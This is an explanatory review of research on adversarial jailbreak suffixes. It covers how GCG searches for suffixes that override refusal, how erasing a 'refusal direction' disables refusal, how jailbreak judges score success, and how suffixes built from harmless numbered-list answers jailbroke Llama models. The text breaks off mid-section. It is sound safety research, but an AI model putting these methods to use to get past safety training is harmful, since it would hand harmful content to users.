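# Adversarial suffixes as dominant features: why one string can jailbreak a model on many requests

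## Refusal, jailbreak suffixes and the meanings of "feature"

An adversarial suffix is a short string that makes a language model comply with a harmful request instead of refusing when someone adds it to the end of the request. The string usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. People rarely write suffixes by hand. A search program finds them by trying changes and keeping the ones that bring the model closer to complying. Suffixes are one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model past its safety training.

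An adversarial suffix found by searching on one request often also works on requests about quite different subjects. To explain this, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Unleashing the Unseen* that a suffix may carry a "feature" strong enough to dominate the model's behavior and override the refusal. The feature may itself be harmless, such as a habit of answering in numbered points. Testing this idea requires knowing how a chat model comes to refuse and how researchers decide that a jailbreak has succeeded. It also requires care with the word "feature", which has at least three meanings in the literature.

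### Safety training and the four parts of a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers first train the model to predict text from the internet, including objectionable text. They then train it to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Training it to refuse is called safety training. The model keeps its ability to produce harmful text, which is why Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described safety training as a repair made after the fact.

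In a suffix attack, the text that the model processes has four parts, in this order:

1. The instruction, which is the harmful request in its original wording.
2. The suffix.
3. The chat-template tokens, fixed markers that the chat software inserts to show that the user's message is over and the model's answer begins.
4. The answer.

Often a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) comes before all of this. The user controls only the instruction and the suffix. The chat-template tokens are the same in every conversation, and they are the last thing the model processes before it starts to answer. So any difference between two conversations in the model's internal state at those tokens must come from the text before them.

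### What the model computes before it answers

For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table with one entry for each vocabulary item. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

Attention is the component of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, with a weight for each earlier token. The other main component works on one position at a time, so a suffix can affect the chat-template tokens only through attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) therefore looks for the effect of suffixes in attention.

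The last hidden state is the vector at the final position after the final layer. A linear map turns it into the probabilities for the next token. Just before the answer begins, this vector therefore determines how likely the model is to start by apologizing or by agreeing.

A token suffix consists of real vocabulary items, so a user could type it. An embedding suffix consists of free vectors that a researcher feeds directly into the model, and in general no text corresponds to them. Zhao and colleagues used both kinds and found embedding suffixes much more effective, which they attributed to the larger search space. However, only someone who runs the model on their own machine can use an embedding suffix. Results about embedding suffixes are therefore evidence about what a model's internals permit, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary user could do.

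Refusal itself leaves a simple trace in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations, meaning the residual-stream vectors, at the chat-template tokens. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}^{\text{harmful}}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}^{\text{harmless}}_j$$

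Each **a** is the activation for one instruction at a given layer and token position, and **r** is the refusal direction. Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation instructions with little effect on the model's other behavior.

A difference of averages could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested it by changing the activations. When they erased the component along **r** from every activation, refusal rates fell on 100 harmful requests. When they added **r** to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the direction is a cause of refusal in those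 models, though not necessarily the only one.

### How GCG finds a suffix

Most of the research on suffixes uses one method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its objective is narrower than one might expect. The search does not aim at a complete harmful answer. A request has many possible answers, and fixing one of them would tie the suffix to that request. GCG aims only at the opening of the answer, a short phrase that agrees to help and restates what the user asked for. For a request *q*, a suffix *s*, chat-template tokens *c* and a desired opening *y\**, the search minimizes

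$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid q, s, c)$$

so that a lower loss means a more probable opening. The bet is that a model which has begun by agreeing will carry on in the same vein, since it writes each new token in the light of those before it. The restatement is there for a reason as well. If the target were bare agreement, a suffix could win by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

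This loss is hard to minimize because tokens are discrete, so the suffix can't be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to roughly estimate, with little computation, which single-token swaps would help. It then runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps to compute their exact losses, keeps the best swap and repeats. To find one suffix for several requests, it sums their losses and adds each new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones.

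This objective concerns only the first few words of the answer, not its writing style, its use of numbered lists or any other property. If a GCG suffix carries such a property, the search picked it up by accident or because it helped meet the objective.

The single-request objective doesn't reward success on other requests either. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix over 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023. This could be ordinary generalization, since a suffix optimized to work on 25 requests may well work on others. But Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each suffix on a single request, and most still worked on some others, which is harder to explain. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*,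 even found suffixes that failed on their own request and succeeded on different ones.

Ball and colleagues distinguish transfer within a model, where a suffix works on a new request, from transfer between models, where it works on a new model. The two may need different explanations, because a pattern found only in one model's activations could explain the first but not the second.

### Counting successes

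Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of requests tried on which it succeeds. For a single suffix on a single model, this fraction also measures the suffix's universality. Deciding what counts as a success is not trivial because studies involve thousands of answers, more than people can read, so researchers use automated judges.

The oldest kind of judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and it counted as successes 64% of the answers that the experts had judged to be failures. The language model Llama-3-70B, given suitable instructions, agreed with the experts 91% of the time.

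Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a further complaint, that many supposed jailbreaks produce answers of no use to anyone. Their judge, also a language model, first decides whether the answer is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

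Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, this score was too high by about 0.01 on average, while phrase matching was too high by 0.48. Part of the gap arises because jailbreaks that defeat safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but answers badly.

The choice of judge still changes results a great deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on 50 requests against three models and scored the answers in three ways:

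| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 18% | 34% | 28% |

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts will succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 each harmful request 100 times with no jailbreak, at a common default setting for randomness. For half of the requests, at least one answer passed the StrongREJECT-style judge. A single refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model always refuses.

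Better judges still disagree, though less often. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six on the same human-labeled answers, using the same general-purpose language model for the five that need one. On a set of 400 answers that included GCG attacks, StrongREJECT's method came second, with 89.5% accuracy, and JailbreakBench's had the lowest F1, a score that penalizes both missed successes and false ones. This raises a slight concern about the results of Ball and colleagues, who relied on JailbreakBench's judge. But Mu replaced the Llama model that judge normally uses, and when Ball and colleagues checked the judge with its usual model against human labels on their own data, the two agreed 98.65% of the time.

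Three sets of test requests come up again and again:

- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, has about 500 harmful instructions. It is repetitive: Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, so that researchers can also catch a model that refuses too much. It remains in use on recent models; *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) applies it to Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8.
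- StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, chosen so that a good answer is possible and a judge can recognize it.

The two newer sets both borrow from AdvBench, so success on a second set does not always independently confirm success on the first.

The main studies of suffixes differ in the requests they use and how they score answers. Zhao and colleagues scored AdvBench answers with GPT-4-turbo, Ben-Tov and colleagues scored AdvBench and StrongREJECT answers with a classifier from StrongREJECT, and Ball and colleagues took both their requests and their judge from JailbreakBench. Comparisons within one study are usually safe, but a 20-point gap between two studies may not reflect a real difference. Scoring errors are a particular problem for the dominant-feature idea. A suffix that forces every answer into a numbered list could produce a harmless list in reply to a harmful request,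 which phrase matching would count as a jailbreak.

### Three things called a "feature"

The oldest of the three senses comes from work on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a number. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label *y*:

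$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

A feature in this sense is a pattern in data that predicts the right output, whether or not a person could see it. Some changes to an input fool a model without directly using such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these changes "adversarial bugs" when they exploit a blind spot in one particular set of model weights.

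Zhao and colleagues mostly use "feature" for something more visible, a recognizable property of the answers (such as verse or a numbered list) that a suffix brings out whatever the request. We can call this a "response feature". The test is to add the suffix to many unrelated prompts and read the answers.

In interpretability research, a feature is a concept that the model represents as a direction in its activations. The refusal direction is an example, and it shows a weakness of this usage, since the label may not match the concept. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does, and they concede that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name. Ball and colleagues use the same formula but describe the direction as the model's representation of harmfulness.

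These senses can come apart in a single experiment. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless prompts, had a model rewrite the answers as poems, and optimized an embedding suffix to make Llama-2-7B produce them. On 500 other harmless prompts, the suffix yielded verse about 95% of the time. By the standard of visible answers, it carries a poetry feature, and a strong one. On 520 harmful requests, however, it succeeded only 3.8% of the time. The last hidden state fits that failure. With the suffix attached to a harmful request, the state correlated at 0.95 with the state for the request alone and at 0.54 with the state for the suffix alone, so the request still had the upper hand. (This compares whole vectors and does not isolate a direction for poetry, so it is a coarse test of the activation sense.)

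The suffix does not obviously carry a feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense either. Every answer in the training data was a poem, so verse could not help distinguish the right answer to one prompt from the right answer to another.

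## The precedent from image classifiers

The idea that a suffix can carry a dominant feature comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "sea lion". Changing the pixels of a dog picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier confidently put it in another class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. Many used to regard adversarial examples as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the very large number of dimensions an image has. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that perturbations often work by changing patterns that really help to classify images.

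### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it comes to rely on any pattern that improves accuracy. A tail or a pair of ears has no special standing. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and then considered what happens to that correlation when an adversary may alter the image. If Δ(*x*) is the set of small changes allowed to the image *x*, a useful feature *f* is robust when

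$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

The infimum represents the most damaging allowed change, so a robust feature still predicts the label after that change. A dog's ears plausibly meet this standard, since no invisible change removes them. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails the test even with γ set to zero, so an adversary can make it predict the wrong class.

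To show that such features exist in real data, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabeled. They chose a new class for each image, perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabeled it with that class. A picture that looks like a dog to people might be labeled "frog". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

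The new class was random in one version of the set and determined by the old class in the other, where every dog became, say, a frog. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and for a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
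| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed classes is the harder test because the visible content of each picture is consistently paired with the wrong label. A classifier that learned "things that look like dogs are frogs" would mislabel nearly every unaltered picture of a dog. Since the new classifier scored 43.7%, it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered pictures.

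This also suggests why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another. Two classifiers that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabeled images, and the original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

Researchers still use the framework. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can mislead classifiers even on unaltered images.

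### Bugs, shortcuts and interference

The relabeling result has a possible flaw. A perturbation toward "frog" might add a trace of ordinary froglike appearance, too faint to see in one picture but consistent across thousands. The new classifier would then be learning robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this by training a simple linear classifier on robust features alone. With random classes, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a fair part of the 63.3% may come from leakage. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet column, not the CIFAR-10 column.) With fixed classes, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who ran the original experiment, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed version partly to rule out this problem. Goh also considered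 that version sounder.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples with no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra classifiers on the same task and searched for perturbations that fooled the target classifier but none of the ten. These perturbations fooled the target 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained classifier 1.7% of the time. Standard perturbations fooled them 99.9% and 82.5% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with fixed classes, training on the standard perturbations gave 33.2% accuracy on ordinary images, and training on the new ones gave 2.8%. So a perturbation can exploit a quirk of one network and contain nothing that another network could learn from.

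Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier had to tell all-black images from all-white ones. The images had some pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand large perturbations, but a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed under a perturbation 90 times smaller.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that if some do, fixing a classifier's bugs will not make it safe. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that classifiers trained on them learned nothing from them, as their account of transfer predicts. The reply is fair, but it concerns transfer between models. A suffix that works on many requests to one model could still be exploiting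 a quirk of that model.

Both kinds occur in practice. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compared each attacked classifier with four copies trained from different random starting points. If the copies changed their answers too, the perturbation had probably altered real patterns in the data. Small perturbations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used real patterns. The bugs were also easily undone. After random flips, crops and similar transformations, about 86% of the adversarial examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label, whereas 95% of the standard ones kept the false label.

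Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that non-robust features are real features. They reasoned that a real feature should be useful under many ways of training, but the relabeling experiment had tested only training with labels. They tried three ways of training without labels, such as having the network fill in hidden parts of an image, and then measured how well a linear classifier could sort images using what the network had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that natural images gave, compared with 79% for robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the 2019 claim without refuting it, since the original definition requires only a correlation with the label. It also means that a pattern can be highly effective on a model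 and still capture little about the data.

A third account starts from the network's internal geometry. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked this to adversarial examples in very small networks, though its authors hesitated to say how far the link held in real ones. The mechanism is simple. Suppose the direction for a target feature overlaps by a small amount ε<sub>i</sub> with the direction for each of *m* other features. An adversary who raises each of those by δ<sub>i</sub> raises the target by

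$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Many negligible terms can add up to a large sum. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure of superposition. They concede that there may be other causes. They explain the relabeling result by arguing that the perturbations activate combinations of useful circuits, so a new network can learn from them.

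If superposition is the main cause, a successful attack could consist of many small nudges to unrelated features, without any single strong feature. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did in the last group of layers in ResNet18. That looks more like widespread interference than one dominant pattern, although many small nudges could also add up to a dominant pattern in a later layer.

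### One perturbation for most images

The perturbations so far were each made for a single image. A suffix that works on many requests has a closer relative in the universal perturbation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined as one small vector *v* that changes the classifier's answer *k* on most images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

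Here ξ limits the size of the vector, and δ is the share of images on which it may fail. The search goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current vector fails on an image, the search adds the smallest further change that works, then shrinks the total back to within ξ.

Under one of the two size limits, the resulting vectors changed the answer on 78% to 94% of unseen images across six networks. A vector computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. Some vectors also worked on other networks, and one made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than 53% of images.

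The search had no target class, yet most of the perturbed images ended up in a few classes, which the researchers called dominant labels. Similarly, a suffix may turn every answer into a list even though GCG didn't optimize for lists. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained their result by geometry, not features. Near different images, the boundaries between classes tend to face in similar directions, so a step in one of those directions crosses many boundaries. They tested this with a random vector from the small set of shared directions. It fooled the classifier on 38% of new images, against 10% for a completely random vector of the same size.

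### The perturbation as feature and the image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave universal perturbations the interpretation that Zhao and colleagues later carried over to suffixes. They fed a classifier the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together. Each time they recorded the logits, the scores for all the classes before the classifier converts them to probabilities. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the logits for each part, *L*<sub>part</sub>, and the logits for the sum, *L*<sub>sum</sub>:

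$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_{\text{part}}, L_{\text{sum}})}{\sigma_{L_{\text{part}}}\,\sigma_{L_{\text{sum}}}}$$

The part with the higher correlation counts as dominant. To check this measure, they took 1,000 pairs of ordinary images and added the two images in each pair together. In 445 cases the classifier gave the mixture the same label as one of the two images, and that image had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

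They then made a universal perturbation that pushes images toward "sea lion". The logits for the perturbed image followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the original image. In effect, the classifier treated the photograph as noise, although a person would see a photograph with a little noise on it. An untargeted universal perturbation was less dominant. A perturbation made for one specific image was not dominant at all, and the logits still followed those for the image even though the classifier got it wrong. So an attack can succeed without a dominant feature, and the theory should apply better to universal suffixes than to ones that work on a single request.

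The main analysis used one image and one network, with further cases in a supplement, so it is weak evidence on its own, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. If images act only as background noise, the choice of images used to make a universal perturbation should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated photo collections, and each sent about 60% of ImageNet test images to the target class on GoogLeNet. Perturbations made from plain white images or random noise worked less well, so the background does need some of the structure of real photographs.

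Dominance did not carry over well between networks. A perturbation made for VGG-19 caused that network to classify 76% of images as sea lions, and the closely related VGG-16 to do so for 45%. It made ResNet-152 misclassify 35% of images, but almost none as sea lions. If suffixes behave the same way, a dominant feature could explain transfer between requests but not transfer between models.

Universal perturbations contain much less of what Ilyas and colleagues called useful features than perturbations made for individual images do. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the relabeling experiment with universal perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. A classifier trained on them reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 74.5% for one trained on perturbations made for individual images. The universal ones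 gave the new classifier less to learn from even though they look more meaningful to people, with bird shapes or cat heads visible in magnified examples. Evidence that a pattern dominates a model's output therefore does not establish that it is a particularly good guide to the data, or the reverse.

### What changes with text

Text had a version of universal perturbations before GCG. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found short token sequences, called triggers, that cause a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one set of triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The triggers transferred to other models and confirmed that models for this task were exploiting biases in the dataset, much as Ilyas and colleagues' account would suggest.

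Even so, several differences limit what we can infer about jailbreaks from the image results. Tokens are discrete, so nobody can change a word imperceptibly, and the set of small changes Δ(*x*) used to define a non-robust feature has no obvious counterpart in text. A suffix also stands next to the request instead of being mixed into it, so the request remains intact and the suffix can dominate only through attention.

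A chat model also writes an answer instead of choosing a class. It has no single vector of class scores to correlate, so Zhao and colleagues used the last hidden state, which most directly affects the first token of the answer. A feature can also affect the output in more ways, because an answer can have a format, a tone and a length as well as a topic.

Models learn to refuse in later training, when they already have the harmful knowledge. A suffix therefore only has to shift the model from refusing to complying, whereas a sea-lion perturbation has to supply the evidence for "sea lion". This makes it plausible that a harmless feature could work. Refusals are seldom numbered lists, so pushing the model strongly toward a numbered list may also push it away from refusing. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the format would be a useful feature for telling compliance from refusal, even though it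 carries no information about whether the request is harmful.

### Four predictions for suffixes

Carried over to language models, the dominant-feature idea makes four predictions that researchers can test:

1. **Harmless data can yield a jailbreaking suffix.** Zhang and colleagues made working perturbations from unrelated photographs. In the same way, a suffix optimized only to reproduce some property of harmless answers should sometimes defeat refusal. It need not always do so, and the poetry suffix described earlier mostly failed.
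2. **Suffixes found by attacks leave a mark on answers to harmless prompts.** If GCG stumbles on strong response features, as the search for universal perturbations stumbled on dominant labels, its suffixes should change harmless answers in recognizable ways. A suffix that merely exploits a bug in the refusal mechanism has no reason to.
3. **The model's state before it answers follows the suffix more than the request.** This should be clearest for the most universal suffixes, since perturbations made for a single image did not dominate. Shared geometry or superposition could produce the same result, so this prediction does less than the others to separate the theories.
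4. **Training on the feature weakens refusal.** In the relabeling experiment, a classifier that trained on perturbations learned something that carried over to ordinary images. By a looser analogy, fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples that share a strong feature should make it refuse less, with no suffix present. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal for other reasons, so a fair test needs a comparison with similar harmless data that lacks the feature.

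## Suffixes extracted from harmless data

If a harmless property of answers can outweigh a harmful request, someone should be able to build a jailbreak from harmless material alone. Zhao and colleagues tested this by collecting harmless answers that shared a style, optimizing a suffix to make a model answer in that style, and attaching the suffix to harmful requests. Suffixes for numbered points produced harmful answers in all four models they tested, while those for verse did so only in the two with weaker safety training.

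Zhao and colleagues first posted the experiment in October 2024 under the title *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*. That version tested only embedding suffixes, on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, with GPT-4-turbo as the only judge. The version published in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, adds token suffixes, Llama 3 and a manual check of the style. The embedding results common to both versions did not change.

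### How the extraction works

The method starts from *N* pairs, each with a prompt *p<sub>i</sub>* and a target answer *t<sub>i</sub>*. It looks for a single suffix *e* that makes the model *F* likely to give every prompt its target answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(F(p_i \oplus e),\, t_i\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the suffix follows the prompt. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the target answer in turn. This loss covers the whole answer, whereas GCG's covers only the opening. Since the same suffix is used with many prompts that have different answers, an effective way to lower the average loss is to push the model toward whatever the answers have in common.

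For an embedding suffix, this loss is enough. The program adjusts the vectors in small steps until the loss stops improving. A token suffix has to end up as real vocabulary items, so Zhao and colleagues add a second term with weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{embed}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{embed}} = \frac{1}{lk}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\lVert e_i - v_j(e_i)\big\rVert$$

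Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is one of the suffix's *l* vectors, and *v<sub>j</sub>*(*e<sub>i</sub>*) is the embedding of the *j*-th closest token in the vocabulary. The term is the average distance from each vector to its *k* nearest real tokens. From time to time the program replaces each vector with the nearest token. This rounding would probably ruin the suffix if the vectors had drifted far from any token, so the extra term is meant to keep them close. GCG avoids this problem because it swaps real tokens from the start.

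### The Poem and Structure datasets

Both datasets use 1,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers for training chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrote the answers in each dataset's style, and GPT-4 filtered out anything harmful or of poor quality. The Poem answers are in couplets or four-line stanzas. The Structure answers are numbered points, usually two to four, whether or not the question needs them. For example, the answer about the capital of France gives Paris as its first point and then explains that the capital "is actually a city, not a country".

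The instructions for the Structure answers specified numbering, a neutral and informative tone, accessible explanations of technical topics, and step-by-step instructions for any procedure. So a suffix that reproduces these answers might carry any of those properties.

For each model, dataset and type of suffix, Zhao and colleagues kept the suffix that did best on the training objective. They added it to 500 harmless Alpaca prompts and checked whether the answers had the intended style, both by hand and with GPT-4-turbo. They also added it to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and used GPT-4-turbo to judge whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the style results from the manual check.

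| Model and suffix type | Poem: answers in verse | Poem: ASR | Structure: answers in points | Structure: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, embeddings | 94.2% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, embeddings | 83.8% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, embeddings | 94.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B, tokens | 74.2% | 66.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
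| Mistral-7B, embeddings | 92.8% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

On Llama-2-7B, the token suffixes each produced their style on about 87% of harmless prompts, but the Structure suffix jailbroke 67.8% of the harmful requests and the Poem suffix none. How reliably a suffix imposes a style on harmless answers therefore doesn't predict whether it can defeat refusal. Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers without a suffix in the same paper's tests, so the Structure suffix caused the jailbreaks.

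The Poem suffix's success on Mistral means much less, because Zhao and colleagues give no rate for Mistral or Vicuna without a suffix. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 20 times each, with no attack. Mistral-7B gave an unsafe answer at least once for 99% of the requests, compared with 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that Mistral had little resistance for a suffix to overcome, though it can't replace the missing baseline, because one success in 20 tries is an easier standard than one in a single try.

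The successful verse answers on Mistral were also less compliant. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers with the Poem embedding suffix averaged 3.58, compared with 4.94 for the Structure suffix. The evidence that a harmless feature can overcome reasonably strong safety training is therefore limited to the Structure suffixes on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Correlating the model's internal states

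Zhao and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that the Structure suffix dominates the request, while the Poem suffix doesn't. They measured dominance with the Pearson correlation, as Zhang and colleagues had done for image classifiers, but used last hidden states instead of class scores. They recorded the state for the request alone (*H<sub>p</sub>*), the suffix alone (*H<sub>s</sub>*) and the two together (*H<sub>p+s</sub>*), then correlated the combined state with each of the others. The correlation is 1 if the entries of the two vectors rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

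Take some invented states with four entries each:

- *H<sub>p</sub>* = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- *H<sub>s</sub>* = (3, 3, −3, −3)
- *H<sub>p+s</sub>* = (4, 2, −2, −4)

Each vector averages zero, so to get a correlation we can multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$r(H_p,H_{p+s}) = \frac{4-2-2+4}{2\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.32, \qquad r(H_s,H_{p+s}) = \frac{12+6+6+12}{6\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.95$$

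The combined state looks much more like the state for the suffix, so in this example the suffix dominates.

Zhao and colleagues tried the measure on two reference cases, using 100 harmful requests, before applying it to their own embedding suffixes on Llama-2-7B:

| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Row of exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG suffix made for each request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
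| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The exclamation marks are a useful control because their correlation of 0.01 shows that two last hidden states need not be alike, even though every conversation ends with the same chat-template tokens. The two correlations can both be high if the states for the request alone and the suffix alone already resemble each other, so they are not shares of influence. For the Poem suffix, they add up to well over 1.

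Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one image did not dominate, but GCG suffixes made for single requests do, and they come close to the Structure suffix on this measure. Dominance measured this way therefore can't by itself explain why some suffixes work on many requests.

The correlations fit the dominance account of the Poem and Structure suffixes, but they would probably look much the same under another mechanism, because to some extent they just reflect which suffix worked. The last hidden state determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. When the Structure suffix succeeds, the answer to a harmful request begins as a list. The suffix on its own plausibly leads to a list as well, so its last hidden state should be similar to that of the request with the suffix. When the Poem suffix fails, the model starts to refuse, just as it does for the bare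 request, so the last hidden states with and without the suffix should be similar.

A correlation can also miss a small change that has a large effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever the fifth entry of its state is positive, and a suffix changes the state from (5, −5, 3, −3, 1, −1) to (5, −5, 3, −3, −1, 1). The correlation between the two states is 66/70, or about 0.94, so the request still seems to dominate the state, but the model has stopped refusing. This could happen in language models, since Arditi and colleagues turned off refusal by erasing one direction among thousands. Showing causation requires an intervention, such as weakening the suffix's influence and checking whether refusal returns. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this by altering attention.

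### Is the list really responsible?

Perhaps any strong disturbance would have worked. Dubey and colleagues weakened refusal by adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested random disturbances inside the model through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. They tried 1,000 random directions on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful requests that it otherwise always refused, and it complied 4.6% of the time on average.

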